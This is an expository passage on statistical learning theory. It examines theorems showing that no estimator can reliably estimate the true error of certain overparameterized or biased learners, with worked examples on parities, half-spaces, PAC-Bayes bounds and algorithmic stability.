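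If the sample is instead 500 random draws, repeated inputs raise the random learner's average error to about 0.30, so the threshold of 1/8 still holds, with some margin. Gastpar and colleagues state the general version as Theorem 2. For a class of large VC dimension d and a sample size n of at most d/2, no estimator is accurate to within about (d − n)/(4d) with a failure probability much below 1/2.

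Theorem 1 extends the exchange to any finite collection of noiseless sources and any number of labels. The random learner now picks each function with its posterior probability, which need not be uniform. By Bayes' rule, P(S, f) is the probability of the sample times the posterior probability of f, which is also the probability that the learner receives S and picks f, so the pairs still match. If an estimate is below ε with probability 1 − γ for the matched learner, it is therefore below ε with the same probability for the random learner. In an (α, β, n)-overparameterized setting, the random learner's true error is above α with probability at least β, so the estimate is too low by more than α − ε with probability at least β − γ. Setting ε = α/2 and γ = β/2 shows that the class is not (α/2, β/2, n)-estimable.

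The theorem is weaker when the posterior strongly favours some targets. A function drawn from the posterior has a mean true error of about 0.19 under the earlier prior that favours few label changes, and 0.25 under the uniform prior. As the posterior concentrates on one target, the random learner's error approaches the matched learner's.

Physicists call this exchange property the Nishimori identity, after Hidetoshi Nishimori's work on disordered magnets. In Bayesian inference, replacing the true value of an unknown quantity with a fresh draw from the posterior does not change any average that involves the data and that quantity. Two independent draws from the posterior therefore disagree with each other as often, on average, as one draw disagrees with the target. Someone who knew the right prior could estimate the random learner's average error by drawing two functions and counting their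 disagreements. This would not help with the matched learner, because its function comes from knowing the target rather than from the posterior.

### How often estimators must fail

Gastpar and colleagues write in a summary table that classes of VC dimension d "are not estimable for at least 49%" of combinations of algorithm and source. The theorem does not prove that every estimator is wrong about roughly half of these combinations, although the wording suggests it does.

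Consider an estimator that always answers (d − m)/2d. With 1,000 inputs and 500 of them in the sample, its answer is 0.25. If the target is uniformly random and the learner is a uniformly random interpolating learner, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of missing the true error by 1/8 or more at

2·exp( −2 · (1/8)² · 1,000² / 500 ) = 2·exp(−62.5),

which is less than one in 10^26. The estimator is right about almost every pair, without even using the fitted function. But it is wrong about every matched learner, because it answers 0.25 and the true error is 0.

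| Estimator | Success with matched learners | Success with random learners |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 100% | almost 0% |
| Always answers (d − m)/2d | 0% | almost 100% |
| Tosses a fair coin between these answers | 50% | about 50% |

An estimate succeeds here if it is within 1/8 of the true error. By Theorem 2, an estimator must do badly in at least one of the two columns. The figure of about half comes from giving the columns equal weight. If a coin toss decides whether to run the matched learner or the random one, every estimator fails at least about half the time. Counting all pairs equally would give matched learners almost no weight, since a random interpolating learner returns the exact target with probability 2^(−500). Below the theorem, Gastpar and colleagues write that an estimator fails on roughly 50% of pairs *if* the second part of the theorem is the one that breaks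 down.

In their example of a set of natural images with arbitrary labels, too, always answering 0.25 performs much better than a random guess for typical interpolating learners, although they say that no estimator would. However, nobody can tell a successful learner from a typical one.

The proof has two further consequences that the paper does not state. Consider an *opposite learner*, whose function agrees with the target on the sample and disagrees with it on every unseen input. Reversing all the unseen labels of a uniformly random target gives another uniformly random consistent function, so this learner's pairs have the same distribution as the matched learner's. With half the inputs unseen, its true error is 0.5. No estimate can be within less than 0.25 of both 0 and 0.5, so no estimator can guarantee an accuracy better than 0.25 for all interpolating learners with a failure probability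 below 1/2. Always answering 0.25 achieves that accuracy, because an interpolating learner's true error must lie between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, then, an estimator that uses the fitted function and the sample can do no better than one that uses only the number of unseen inputs. Theorem 2 gives the weaker figure of 1/8 because it uses a random learner instead of the contrived opposite learner.

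The second consequence is a limit on valid upper bounds. Suppose a bound on true error fails at most 5% of the time for every learner and source. The random learner's true error is above 0.2 except about one time in 200,000, so the bound can be below 0.2 for that learner at most about 5% of the time. By the exchange argument, when the matched learner has found the target and its true error is 0, the bound is still below 0.2 in at most about 5% of cases, averaged over all targets.

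This still leaves room for useful bounds, because 5% of 2^1,000 targets is enormous. Suppose someone writes down a list of a million functions before seeing any data. The chance that some function on the list has a true error above 0.034 and still fits 500 random examples is at most 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.034)^500, or about 3%. So a rule that returns 0.034 if the fitted function is on the list and fits the sample, and 1 otherwise, is a valid bound for every learner and every noiseless source. The rule uses only the fitted function and the sample, and it is tight for any learner that returns a function on the list. It doesn't contradict the theorem, since a uniformly random target is almost never on the list. If real targets are simple and the list contains the simple functions, the bound could be tight for every target that arises in practice.

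The difficulty is deciding which functions to list. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose we observe that a function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits these observations, and so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, but the first maps 0 to 0 and the second maps 0 to 9. The first belongs to the class of all functions a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class of all functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes have 361 members, and learning theory gives them the same guarantee and no reason to prefer either.

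Most people would use experience to choose the first class, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience can't ultimately justify the choice. If any sequence of target functions is possible, the functions that solved earlier problems carry no information about the one that solves the next. They conclude that some bias must come from outside the data, and they favour functions that have short programs given the information already available. Their argument is about learning with no prior assumptions, so an engineer can still assume that next year's photographs will resemble this year's.

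### A half-space and its margin

Gastpar and colleagues use a geometric example to show how margin bounds, a well-known type of bound, can be loose. The inputs are points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the class consists of *half-spaces*, which divide the sphere with a flat boundary through its centre and label the two sides differently. The *margin* γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. A margin bound is a formula f(γ) whose value is low only when the margin is large.

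Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over the sphere and the learner favours one half-space, which happens to be the target. It always returns the target, so its training error, its true error and the gap between them are all 0. But inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the margin is small and f(γ) is large. With 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the nearest example is typically about 0.00008 from the boundary. Classical margin bounds are informative only when 1/γ² is well below the number of examples, and here 1/γ² is around 160 million.

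This alone shows only that the margin is the wrong quantity to use for this learner and source. With a million examples, the margin would be even smaller, yet VC theory would guarantee a low true error for every consistent half-space. But with 500 examples, the exchange argument shows that no other formula would work either.

Suppose the target half-space has a uniformly random direction and a second half-space is drawn from the posterior. Anything calculated from a half-space and the sample, including the margins, has the same distribution for both. The 500 training inputs span only 500 of the 1,000 dimensions. About half of the squared length of the target's unit normal vector lies in the other 500, and the labels give no information about the direction of that part. The normal vectors of the two half-spaces are therefore nearly always at least about 60 degrees apart. Two half-spaces disagree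 on a fraction of the sphere equal to the angle between their normal vectors divided by 180 degrees, so the second half-space has a true error of at least about 1/3. An accurate estimator would have to return 0 for the target and at least about 1/3 for the second half-space, but its input has the same distribution in both cases.

Some theorists call margin bounds tight in a different sense. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved a bound that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the margin, the fraction of training examples with that margin, the failure probability and the sample size. Roughly, no formula using only those quantities can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The bound still need not be close to the true error for every learner and source, and it can't be close for the learner that favours its target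 half-space.

### Which published bounds the theorem covers

Theorem 2 applies to any formula that depends only on the hypothesis class, the fitted function and the sample. Gastpar and colleagues argue that these formulas include several well-known families of bounds.

| Family of bounds | Main quantity in the formula |
|---|---|
| VC | VC dimension of the class, divided by the sample size |
| Rademacher | How well functions in the class can fit random labels on the sample's inputs |
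| Norm | Size of the fitted network's weights |
| Margin | Distance between the training examples and the decision boundary |
| Sharpness | How much random change to the weights the network tolerates before its training error rises |
| PAC-Bayes with a fixed prior | Distance between the learner's distribution over functions and one chosen before seeing the data |

VC and Rademacher bounds are the clearest cases, but the theorem adds little to what people already knew about them. With 1,000 shattered inputs and 500 examples, the VC quantity is 2. If the 500 inputs are all different, the class can fit any random labels on them perfectly, so the main term of the Rademacher bound is also 2. Both exceed 1, the largest possible error.

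PAC-Bayes bounds show more clearly where assumptions enter. They apply to a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over functions, and they compare Q with a prior distribution P. When the training error is zero, the version that Gastpar and colleagues cite bounds the average true error by

√( (D(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ),

where D(Q‖P), the relative entropy, measures how far Q is from P. Suppose P is uniform over all labellings of the 1,000 inputs and Q is uniform over those consistent with 500 different inputs. Then D(Q‖P) is 500·ln 2, or about 347, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is about 0.60, although the average true error is only about 0.25. If P instead gives all its weight to one function and the learner returns that function, D(Q‖P) is 0 and the bound is about 0.10. The second bound is lower only because someone guessed the function before seeing the data. The formula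 is valid for any prior fixed in advance, but how tight it is depends on how well the prior matches the target.

Gastpar and colleagues apply this reasoning to a 2017 paper by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, which gave the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for some realistic overparameterized networks. They attribute the low bounds to unstated assumptions, such as that the training method usually finds a flat solution close to its starting point. This is a fair account of why the bounds were low, but if the assumptions had been wrong, the bounds would have been high and still valid.

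Gastpar and colleagues are cautious about how much the theorem covers. In their paper, they say only that the category "may arguably include some subset" of the bounds they list, and they call their own position expansive. They also list objections that other researchers could reasonably make and invite readers to form their own opinion. In slides from November 2025, they present VC, Rademacher, norm, margin and sharpness bounds as typical formulas based on the fitted function and the sample.

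One of these objections is that practical problems may not be overparameterized in the paper's sense, because real sources may leave fewer possibilities open than the theorem assumes. For instance, if the target is known to be on the list of a million functions, 500 examples are enough to ensure that every function on the list that fits them is accurate, and the theorem no longer applies. But this objection relies on an assumption about the sources, and Gastpar and colleagues ask only that authors state such assumptions, whether about the sources or the learning algorithm.

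Another objection is that a bound needn't be tight for every learner and source, since one can calculate it for a particular trained network and see whether it is tight. This works when the result is low, because a valid bound of 0.05 can exceed the true error by at most 0.05, whatever the bound would be for other networks. But a result of 0.6 could mean either that the network is bad or that the bound is loose, and telling which requires other evidence, such as held-out data.

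The most difficult objection is that norm and sharpness bounds may not be independent of the learning algorithm. Their formulas don't mention the algorithm, but they use the network's weights, and different weights can produce the same function. The theorem still applies if every learner stores a given function with the same weights, because the matched and random learners then return the same weights equally often. Real training methods can reach different weights for the same function, depending on the starting point, the order of the examples and how hard the labels were to fit. The weights can therefore carry information about the training process that the function does not. Gastpar and colleagues accept that a sharpness measure that doesn't work for every algorithm might still be a good estimator for networks trained from a random starting point by stochastic gradient descent, the standard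 method of adjusting weights in small steps.

Ebtekar and colleagues also say that, after much investigation, it remains unclear whether classical theory can explain why practical networks avoid overfitting, meaning a much higher error on new data than on training data. They count the theorem among several "meaningful negative results" on this broader question, but they cite work that points the other way, including the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy.

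## Estimating when the learning algorithm is also known

The exchange argument works because an estimator receives identical inputs from the matched learner and the random learner. It no longer applies when the learning algorithm is also an input. As explained earlier, training error is an accurate estimate for a learner that always returns the same function, while (d − m)/2d is accurate for the random learner on almost every target. No single formula is accurate for both learners, but an estimator that is given the learning algorithm can use a different formula for each.

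Gastpar and colleagues therefore also studied estimators of the form E(A, S), which receive a complete description of the algorithm. They call a learner estimable if one such estimator meets the earlier accuracy requirement for that learner on every noiseless source. Constant learners are estimable, so no theorem can rule out every learner. The paper instead proves a trade-off in which a learner that does well on a suitably rich set of targets, in an overparameterized setting, is not estimable. A and S together show which function the learner returned and how it chose that function, but they may not show whether the target is one that suits the learner.

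### Two parities that fit one sample

Each set of positions in a string of bits defines a *parity function*, which labels a string 1 if an odd number of its bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three-bit strings have eight parity functions, one for each set of positions. The function for the empty set labels every string 0.

Suppose the eight inputs are equally likely and the sample is (110, 1), (001, 0). The second example rules out every parity that includes the third bit, and the first example requires exactly one of the other two bits. That leaves two candidates, "first bit" and "second bit". If the learner returns a parity that ignores the first bit whenever one fits, it returns "second bit".

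If the target is "second bit", the true error is 0. If the target is "first bit", the learner's function is wrong on 010, 011, 100 and 101, so the true error is 1/2. An estimator given the sample, the returned function and the learner's rule must still output the same number in both cases. An estimate of 1/4 is off by 1/4 in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

This sample is not unusual. The labels of two random inputs determine whether the target includes the first bit only if one of the inputs is 100 or the two differ only in the first bit. Of the 64 possible pairs of inputs, 21 meet this condition. For the other 43, equal numbers of parities with and without the first bit fit the sample, so it provides no evidence about whether the learner's preference was right.

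### The coupling proof

Theorem 3 of Gastpar and colleagues generalises this example. Divide the possible targets into those the learner favours and the rest. Picking a favoured target at random and drawing n examples gives a distribution P₀ over samples, and picking from the rest gives a distribution P₁. The *total variation distance* between them is

TV = ½ · Σ |P₀(s) − P₁(s)|,

where the sum runs over all possible samples s. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no sample can come from both. If a fair coin decides the group and someone has to guess the group from the sample, they can be right with probability at most (1 + TV)/2. In the three-bit example, TV is 21/64, or about 0.33, so even the best guesser is right only about 66% of the time.

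A *coupling* draws two samples together, not necessarily independently, so that S₀ has distribution P₀ and S₁ has distribution P₁. The smaller of P₀(s) and P₁(s), summed over every possible sample s, equals 1 − TV. With that probability, we can draw one sample in proportion to these smaller values and use it as both S₀ and S₁. Otherwise, we draw the two samples separately from what remains of each distribution. In the three-bit example, the coupled samples coincide with probability 43/64.

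Suppose TV is at most 1 − γ, so the coupled samples coincide with probability at least γ. Suppose also that the learner's true error is below ε on favoured targets with probability at least 1 − δ, and at least α on the other targets with probability at least 1 − κ. By a union bound, with probability at least γ − δ − κ, the samples coincide and the learner succeeds on the favoured target but fails on the other.

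In that event, the estimator receives the same algorithm and the same sample in both cases, so it gives the same answer. One true error is below ε and the other is at least α, so no number is within (α − ε)/2 of both. The estimator's failure probabilities for the two groups therefore add up to at least γ − δ − κ, and at least one of them is at least (γ − δ − κ)/2.

The overparameterized setting supplies the value of κ. By definition, every learner's error reaches α with probability at least β when the target comes from the whole family. If the two groups are equally large and the learner fails on favoured targets with probability at most δ, it must fail on the others with probability at least 2β − δ. Then κ is 1 − 2β + δ, and half of γ − δ − κ is

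η = γ/2 + β − δ − 1/2.

The learner is therefore not estimable with accuracy (α − ε)/2 and any failure probability below η. Making the learner more accurate (smaller ε) increases how far the estimator misses, and making it more reliable (smaller δ) increases the probability of a miss. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can't "perform well and be certain of it when it does".

They also state that every estimator fails with probability η on average over all the sources, whatever the sizes of the two groups. The proof supports this only when the groups are equally large, or when a fair coin first chooses the group. If one group is much larger, an estimator can do well on average by giving the right answer for that group and ignoring the other.

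Statisticians call this kind of argument Le Cam's two-point method. In its basic form, if a quantity's values under two sources are at least 2s apart, then every estimator misses by at least s with probability at least (1 − TV)/2 under at least one of them. The earlier lower bound for validation data, which reduced the problem to telling two coins apart, is a simple case. Theorem 3 replaces each source with a group of sources. The quantity it concerns also depends on the sample, so the proof has to subtract δ and κ.

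Gastpar and colleagues note that performing badly need not make a learner's error easier to estimate, though the word "trade-off" could suggest that it does. For any learner covered by the theorem, reversing every label its function gives leaves the error just as hard to estimate. In the three-bit example, the reversed learner is much worse, with a true error of 1 or 1/2 instead of 0 or 1/2.

### How large the effect is for linear functions

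To put numbers on the theorem, Gastpar and colleagues extend parities to more labels. Let q be a prime number and let each input be a list of d numbers from 0 to q − 1. A linear function multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by q:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d·x_d (mod q).

When q = 2, the linear functions are the parity functions. Two different linear functions agree on exactly 1/q of all inputs, because their difference is also a linear function and is zero on that fraction of inputs. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, a learner that returns a linear function has a true error of either 0 or 1 − 1/q.

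These learners have what the paper calls a linear bias. For each sample size n up to d, such a learner favours an n-dimensional space of qⁿ linear functions and returns one of them whenever one fits the sample. In the three-bit example, this space consists of the four parities that leave out the first bit. The proof compares the favoured functions with an equally large set of functions that differ from them in a single coefficient. For samples of about ten or more examples, the quantities in Theorem 3 are as follows.

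| Quantity | Parities (2 labels) | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|
| True error if the learner returns the wrong function | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Probability that the learner finds a favoured target | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Probability that the coupled samples coincide | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Resulting failure probability η | 0.025 | above 0.4 |

Theorem 4 covers every q. With 11 labels, about as many as in common image collections, every estimator is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4. An estimator that outputs 0 or 0.91 with equal probability is right half the time, so the best estimator is only slightly better. As q grows, η approaches 1/2 and this advantage disappears.

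More labels make estimation harder for two reasons. A random sample of n inputs is more likely to rule out all but one favoured function, so the learner does better on favoured targets. The sample is also less likely to reveal the one coefficient that separates the two groups. For parities, the sample fairly often leaves several favoured functions possible, and it fairly often reveals the coefficient. The general proof subtracts all these failure probabilities, so its bound is close to zero. In the three-bit example, the formula for η gives about 0.10, although the best estimator is off by 1/4 or more about 41% of the time.

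Theorem 5 therefore treats parities directly. For every learner with a linear bias and every n up to d − 1, any estimator is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14. For deterministic learners and n from 6 to d, this probability is at least 0.32.

The figure of 0.32 comes from the case n = d. With probability about 0.29, the d random inputs determine the target, and the estimator can safely answer 0. With probability about 0.58, exactly two parities fit, and half the time the learner has returned the wrong one. Larger ties occur with probability about 0.13. The learner is then usually wrong, so 1/2 is the best answer, but it fails on the occasions when the learner is right. The failures add up to 0.32. When n is smaller than d, the same calculation gives a failure probability of at least 0.39.

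Randomised learners are easier to assess because the paper defines their true error as an average over their random choices. If a learner chooses between "first bit" and "second bit" by a fair coin toss, its average error is 1/4 whichever is the target, so the estimator can output 1/4. The proof for randomised learners therefore counts only samples that fit exactly one favoured function and exactly one from the other group. Such samples occur with probability more than 0.57 × 0.5, and every estimator fails on at least half of them, which gives the figure of 0.14.

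Feldman and colleagues confirm that this notion of estimability matches their own, except that they measure accuracy by mean squared error. For a deterministic parity learner with n = d, the best estimator has a mean squared error of about 0.042, compared with 0.0625 for always answering 1/4. They describe the result more narrowly than Gastpar and colleagues do, as a trade-off that may exist for a known algorithm and does exist for algorithms that learn parities and linear functions over finite fields.

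### From parities to nearly orthogonal functions

In their 2025 paper, Gastpar and colleagues replaced the algebra of parities with a looser condition. If labels are written as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the product of two functions' labels on an input is +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree. A set of functions is *ε-orthogonal* if the average of this product over uniformly distributed inputs is between −ε and ε for every two functions in the set. When ε is small, any two of the functions disagree on about half the inputs. Parities meet the condition with ε = 0.

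The learner's bias is also simpler to state than before. For a set F of functions, an *F-interpolating* learner returns a member of F whenever one fits the sample. Suppose F is nearly orthogonal and has roughly 2ⁿ members, where n is the sample size. Then there is a collection of sources with targets in F on which every estimator, even one designed for this learner, is off by almost 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16.

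The result depends on F containing about 2ⁿ functions. Each example rules out about half of the wrong functions, so about one in 2ⁿ of them fits all n examples. With F this large, the learner often has to choose between the target and one rival, as in the three-bit example. A set of only 2n functions would be far too small. With 100 examples and 200 functions, the expected number of wrong functions that fit is 200/2¹⁰⁰, so the learner would almost certainly find the target and the estimator could return 0.

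A companion theorem applies to every class of sufficiently large VC dimension d. If n is at most √d/10, the class contains a subset F, and there is a collection of sources with targets in F, such that every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6 for every F-interpolating learner. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, this theorem applies to samples of up to 100 examples, while the earlier theorem for estimators that don't know the algorithm applies to samples of up to 500,000. Gastpar and colleagues list the range between √d and d as an open problem. For some classes the limit extends much further than √d. For example, the parities on d bits have VC dimension d, and Theorem 5 applies to them with n as large as d.

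These theorems show more clearly than Theorem 3 how the learner affects the limit. In Theorem 3, the strength of the limit depends on a total variation distance that has to be calculated for each algorithm and family, whereas here it depends on which functions the learner favours, how many there are and how far apart they are.

### Learnable families without tight bounds

The 2025 paper stresses that a family of sources can be learnable, meaning that some algorithm does well on it, and still lack a tight bound for another algorithm.

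Suppose every label is 0, and a source draws its inputs uniformly either from the four three-bit strings whose first bit is 1 or from the four whose second bit is 1. A learner that always answers 0 is never wrong. A second learner is designed only for inputs whose second bit is 1. It returns the function "0 if the second bit is 1, and 1 otherwise" whenever that function fits the sample. If the sample contains only the inputs 110 and 111, the function fits and either source is possible. The function's true error is 1/2 for the first source and 0 for the second, so the best estimate is again off by 1/4, even though a perfect learner exists for this family of sources.

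This example needs sources with different input distributions. If all the sources shared a known input distribution, an estimator could run the accurate learner on the same sample and measure how often the two learners' functions disagreed. Because the accurate learner's function is close to the target, the disagreement rate would be close to the other learner's true error. Learnability would then be enough to make every algorithm estimable on average over the family.

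Tight bounds can also exist without learnability, as with the memorising learner described earlier. If a learner does well across a whole family, its error there is easy to estimate, because 0 is nearly always close to the true value. Theorem 3 concerns learners that do well on one part of a family and badly on the rest.

### What a few spare examples do

The definition of a linear bias includes the assumption that the dimension of the favoured space equals the number of examples. For parities, n independent examples are just enough to single out one function from an n-dimensional space, so none are left to test whether the target belongs to that space.

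Suppose instead that the favoured parities form a space of dimension k, smaller than n, and that the target lies outside it. A given favoured parity disagrees with the target on half of all inputs, so it fits n random examples with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^k favoured parities. The probability that at least one of them fits is therefore at most

2^k · 2^(−n) = 2^(−(n−k)).

Each example beyond the first k at least halves this bound. The exact probability, for large k, is slightly lower.

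| Spare examples (n − k) | Upper bound | Actual probability that a favoured parity fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With ten spare examples, a simple estimator works. It gives an estimate of 0 if a favoured parity fits the sample and 1/2 if none does. If the target is favoured, the estimator is wrong only when the learner returns a different favoured parity that also fits, which has a probability below 1/1,024. If the target is not favoured, the estimator is wrong when a favoured parity fits by chance, which has a probability of at most 1/1,024. It is also wrong when the learner picks the target by luck from the other parities, which has the same maximum probability if the inputs have at least ten more bits than there are examples. In either case, the estimator fails with a probability of at most 0.2%.

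Such a learner does well on 2^k targets, and an estimator can detect when it has done so. Theorem 3 still holds, because the two groups of samples are now so easy to tell apart that η is negative and the theorem gives no limit. But the example contradicts the general claim that an algorithm can't both perform well and have its performance reliably confirmed. Constant learners are the extreme case, because they have a single favoured function and need no examples to choose it, which leaves every example for estimating the error.

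Real learners rarely have a sharp boundary between favoured functions and the rest. Suppose a learner ranks all parities in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits n examples. It almost always finds a target ranked among the first 2^(n−10). It almost never finds one ranked beyond 2^(n+10), because about a thousand or more earlier parities typically also fit the sample. An estimator that outputs an error of 0 when the returned function is among the first 2^(n−10), and 1/2 otherwise, is correct at least 99.8% of the time for both kinds of target. Only targets ranked between those limits are hard to assess.

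How much that matters depends on the prior over targets. If the first 2ⁿ parities are equally likely, more than 99.9% of them fall in the hard range. A prior closer to the simplicity bias of the small networks described earlier would make the target equally likely to fall in each doubling of the rank. With 1,000 examples, the hard range then covers only 20 of about 1,000 doublings, so the target has about a 2% chance of being in it. At every sample size, though, some targets are at the edge of what the learner can find, and the limit holds for those.

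An estimator can't create spare examples from the ones it has. Axelrod, Garg, Sharan and Valiant studied in 2020 how to turn a sample into a larger one that is close in distribution to independent draws. *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification* (2026) applies this idea to a general problem that includes estimating the true error of a known learner. For discrete sources, its method copies one example and shuffles the copy in with the others. The copy is hard to distinguish from a new draw only if samples from the source often contain repeats. A sample of twenty random 20-bit strings has a less than 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a repeat, so a copied string would be easy to detect. The copy would also rule out only the parities that the original had ruled out.

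### Whether trained networks meet the premises

Gastpar and colleagues argue that their results apply to at least some neural networks. A simple fully connected network can represent every parity function. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that specially designed networks can learn a suitable set of parities by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Theorem 3 therefore covers some networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

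Those networks are unlike the ones engineers normally use. Ordinary networks tend to favour simple functions, and the small network that Mingard and colleagues tested could do worse than chance on the parity of all its inputs. If a network doesn't learn the favoured set, the theorem places no limit on estimating its error, so the parity results don't show that an image classifier's error is hard to estimate. They do show that a general proof can't cover every network trained by gradient descent, so a tight bound has to use some further property of the architecture, the training method or the data.

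Earlier impossibility results concerned more familiar learners but ruled out fewer kinds of bound. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019) and Peter Bartlett and Philip Long (2021) proved that some known algorithms have no tight bounds based on uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to true error for many functions at once. According to Gastpar and colleagues, these proofs concern linear classifiers with inputs from a Gaussian distribution. Theorem 3 applies to any bound, but only for learners with a suitable bias.

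For practical networks, how well the true error can be estimated depends largely on whether the number of favoured functions is large compared with the sample. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) found that networks whose weights are random, except that the network must fit the sample, typically generalize well if a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels. Since narrow networks can represent far fewer functions, this suggests that the favoured set may be fairly small even when the trained network is very large.

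Counting functions gives a rough estimate of the sample needed. A teacher with 1,000 weights of eight bits each can represent at most 2^8,000 functions. Any one of them with a true error above 0.05 fits all n examples with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. With about 108,000 examples, the chance that any such function fits is below one in a thousand. A parity learner would need only 8,010 examples for the same number of functions, because functions that are wrong half the time are easier to rule out than functions that are nearly right. The estimate for the teacher doesn't depend on how many weights the trained network has.

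The count also works only if the target is close to some narrow network and the learner returns one of the favoured functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, is optimistic about such assumptions and argues that long-standing bounds for countable sets of functions, together with PAC-Bayes bounds, can explain why large networks generalize. His key idea is a *soft inductive bias*, which allows every function but favours some over others, much like the ranked list of parities above. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a soft preference can ensure a good fit to the sample but can't guarantee low error on new data unless it suits the problem. The parity calculation is consistent with both points, because a bound can be low when the target is well inside the favoured region, but no preference can favour every target.

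Gastpar and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that a bound meant to be tight for a particular algorithm on every source should come with an explicit assumption that prevents the algorithm from learning any favoured set to which Theorem 3 applies. The unstated assumptions they see behind Dziugaite and Roy's low bounds may be of this kind. The calculation with spare examples supports requiring an explicit assumption, and shows that limiting how many functions the learner favours relative to the sample size would also meet the requirement.

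Another possible assumption is that the learning algorithm is stable. The abstract of the 2025 paper by Gastpar and colleagues attributes the failure of tight bounds to inductive biases that make a learner unstable. A parity learner is unstable because changing one label can make it return a function that disagrees with the old one on half of all inputs. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) derives conditions under which networks that fit the sample with the smallest possible weights are stable. Gradient descent doesn't always find the smallest weights that fit, so the result applies to a trained network only if someone also shows that its training method behaves similarly and that the conditions hold for its data.

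## Stability, and when the training sample does reveal the error

Unlike parity learners, some learners are stable, meaning that they change little when one training example is removed. For many stable learners, the training sample does reveal the true error. Statisticians have studied stability since the late 1970s and have defined several versions of it, with different consequences for estimation.

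### Three kinds of stability

*Uniform stability*, which Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced in 2002, is the strictest version. A learner is uniformly γ-stable if replacing any one example in any sample changes its loss on every possible test example by at most γ. A deterministic learner that outputs labels has a loss of 0 or 1 on each test example, so any change in that loss is a change of 1. If γ is below 1, such a learner can meet the condition only by returning the same function for every sample. Uniform stability is therefore useful mainly for learners with numerical outputs.

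*Prediction stability* depends on the source as well as the learner. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call a learner (ε, δ)-stable for samples of size n if

P( |h_n(x) − h_{n−1}(x)| > ε ) ≤ δ,

where h_n is the function fitted to all n examples, h_{n−1} is the function fitted without the last one, and x is a new input. If the learner is randomised, both runs use the same random choices.

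*Loss stability* concerns only the true error. Let S⁻ be the sample after someone removes r of its examples. A learner is loss-stable if, for some small s and β,

|L_D(A(S)) − L_D(A(S⁻))| ≤ s with probability at least 1 − β.

| Kind of stability | What must change little | Where this must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The loss on each test example | Every sample and every test example |
| Prediction | The prediction for a new input | Most samples and inputs from the source |
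| Loss | The true error | Most samples from the source |

When the outputs are labels, prediction stability implies loss stability, because the true error can't change by more than the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. Loss stability doesn't imply prediction stability, however. Suppose a learner memorises 5,000 of 10,000 inputs and labels the rest with a pseudo-random rule seeded with the whole sample. Removing one example changes about half of the predictions on unseen inputs, or a quarter of all predictions. But for any given target, about half of the pseudo-random labels are wrong, so the true error stays close to 0.25.

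This learner also lacks *hypothesis stability*, another condition from Bousquet and Elisseeff's paper. This condition bounds the average size of the change in loss over new examples. Mistakes that appear on some inputs and disappear on others cancel in the true error but not in that average.

### Removing several examples at once

Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2025 that a learner has a tight bound on a collection of sources if its loss is stable enough there when it loses several examples at once. A simple estimator shows why. Remove r examples from the sample, run the learner on the remaining examples to get a function g, and measure g's error on the r examples. Write T for the removed examples and h for the function fitted to the full sample. Then

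|L_T(g) − L_D(h)| ≤ |L_T(g) − L_D(g)| + |L_D(g) − L_D(h)|.

The removed examples played no part in choosing g, so by Hoeffding's inequality the first term on the right is at most √( ln(2/δ) / 2r ), except with probability δ. Loss stability keeps the second term below s, except with probability β. With probability at least 1 − δ − β, the estimate therefore differs from the true error of h by at most the sum of these two margins, and adding that sum to the estimate gives an upper bound on the true error.

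With r = 1, the estimate is always 0 or 1, so it gives very little information. Removing more examples makes the test more precise but takes g further from h. Suppose each removal shifts the true error by at most 0.00001, and δ is 0.05. Adding the margin for this shift to the margin for sampling error gives a total of 0.010 + 0.043 = 0.053 when 1,000 examples are removed, 0.017 + 0.033 = 0.050 when 1,700 are removed, and 0.050 + 0.019 = 0.069 when 5,000 are removed.

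The theorem uses the same average over sources as the limits in the 2025 paper, so it allows the learner to be unstable on a few sources. It also explains why spare examples helped the parity learner: with ten spare examples, it usually returns the same function after losing a few examples.

### Nearest neighbours and leave-one-out

A nearest-neighbour learner stores the sample and gives each new input the label of the closest stored input. If no input repeats, it fits any labelling of the sample, so its training error is always 0 and can't be used to estimate its true error. It can return an unlimited variety of functions.

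The nearest-neighbour rule is nevertheless very stable. If we break ties at random, each of the n examples is equally likely to be the closest to a new input. Removing one example can change the prediction only if that example was the closest, which has probability 1/n. If the k nearest neighbours vote on the label, the probability of a change is at most k/n. This holds for every source, with or without label noise, and in any number of dimensions.

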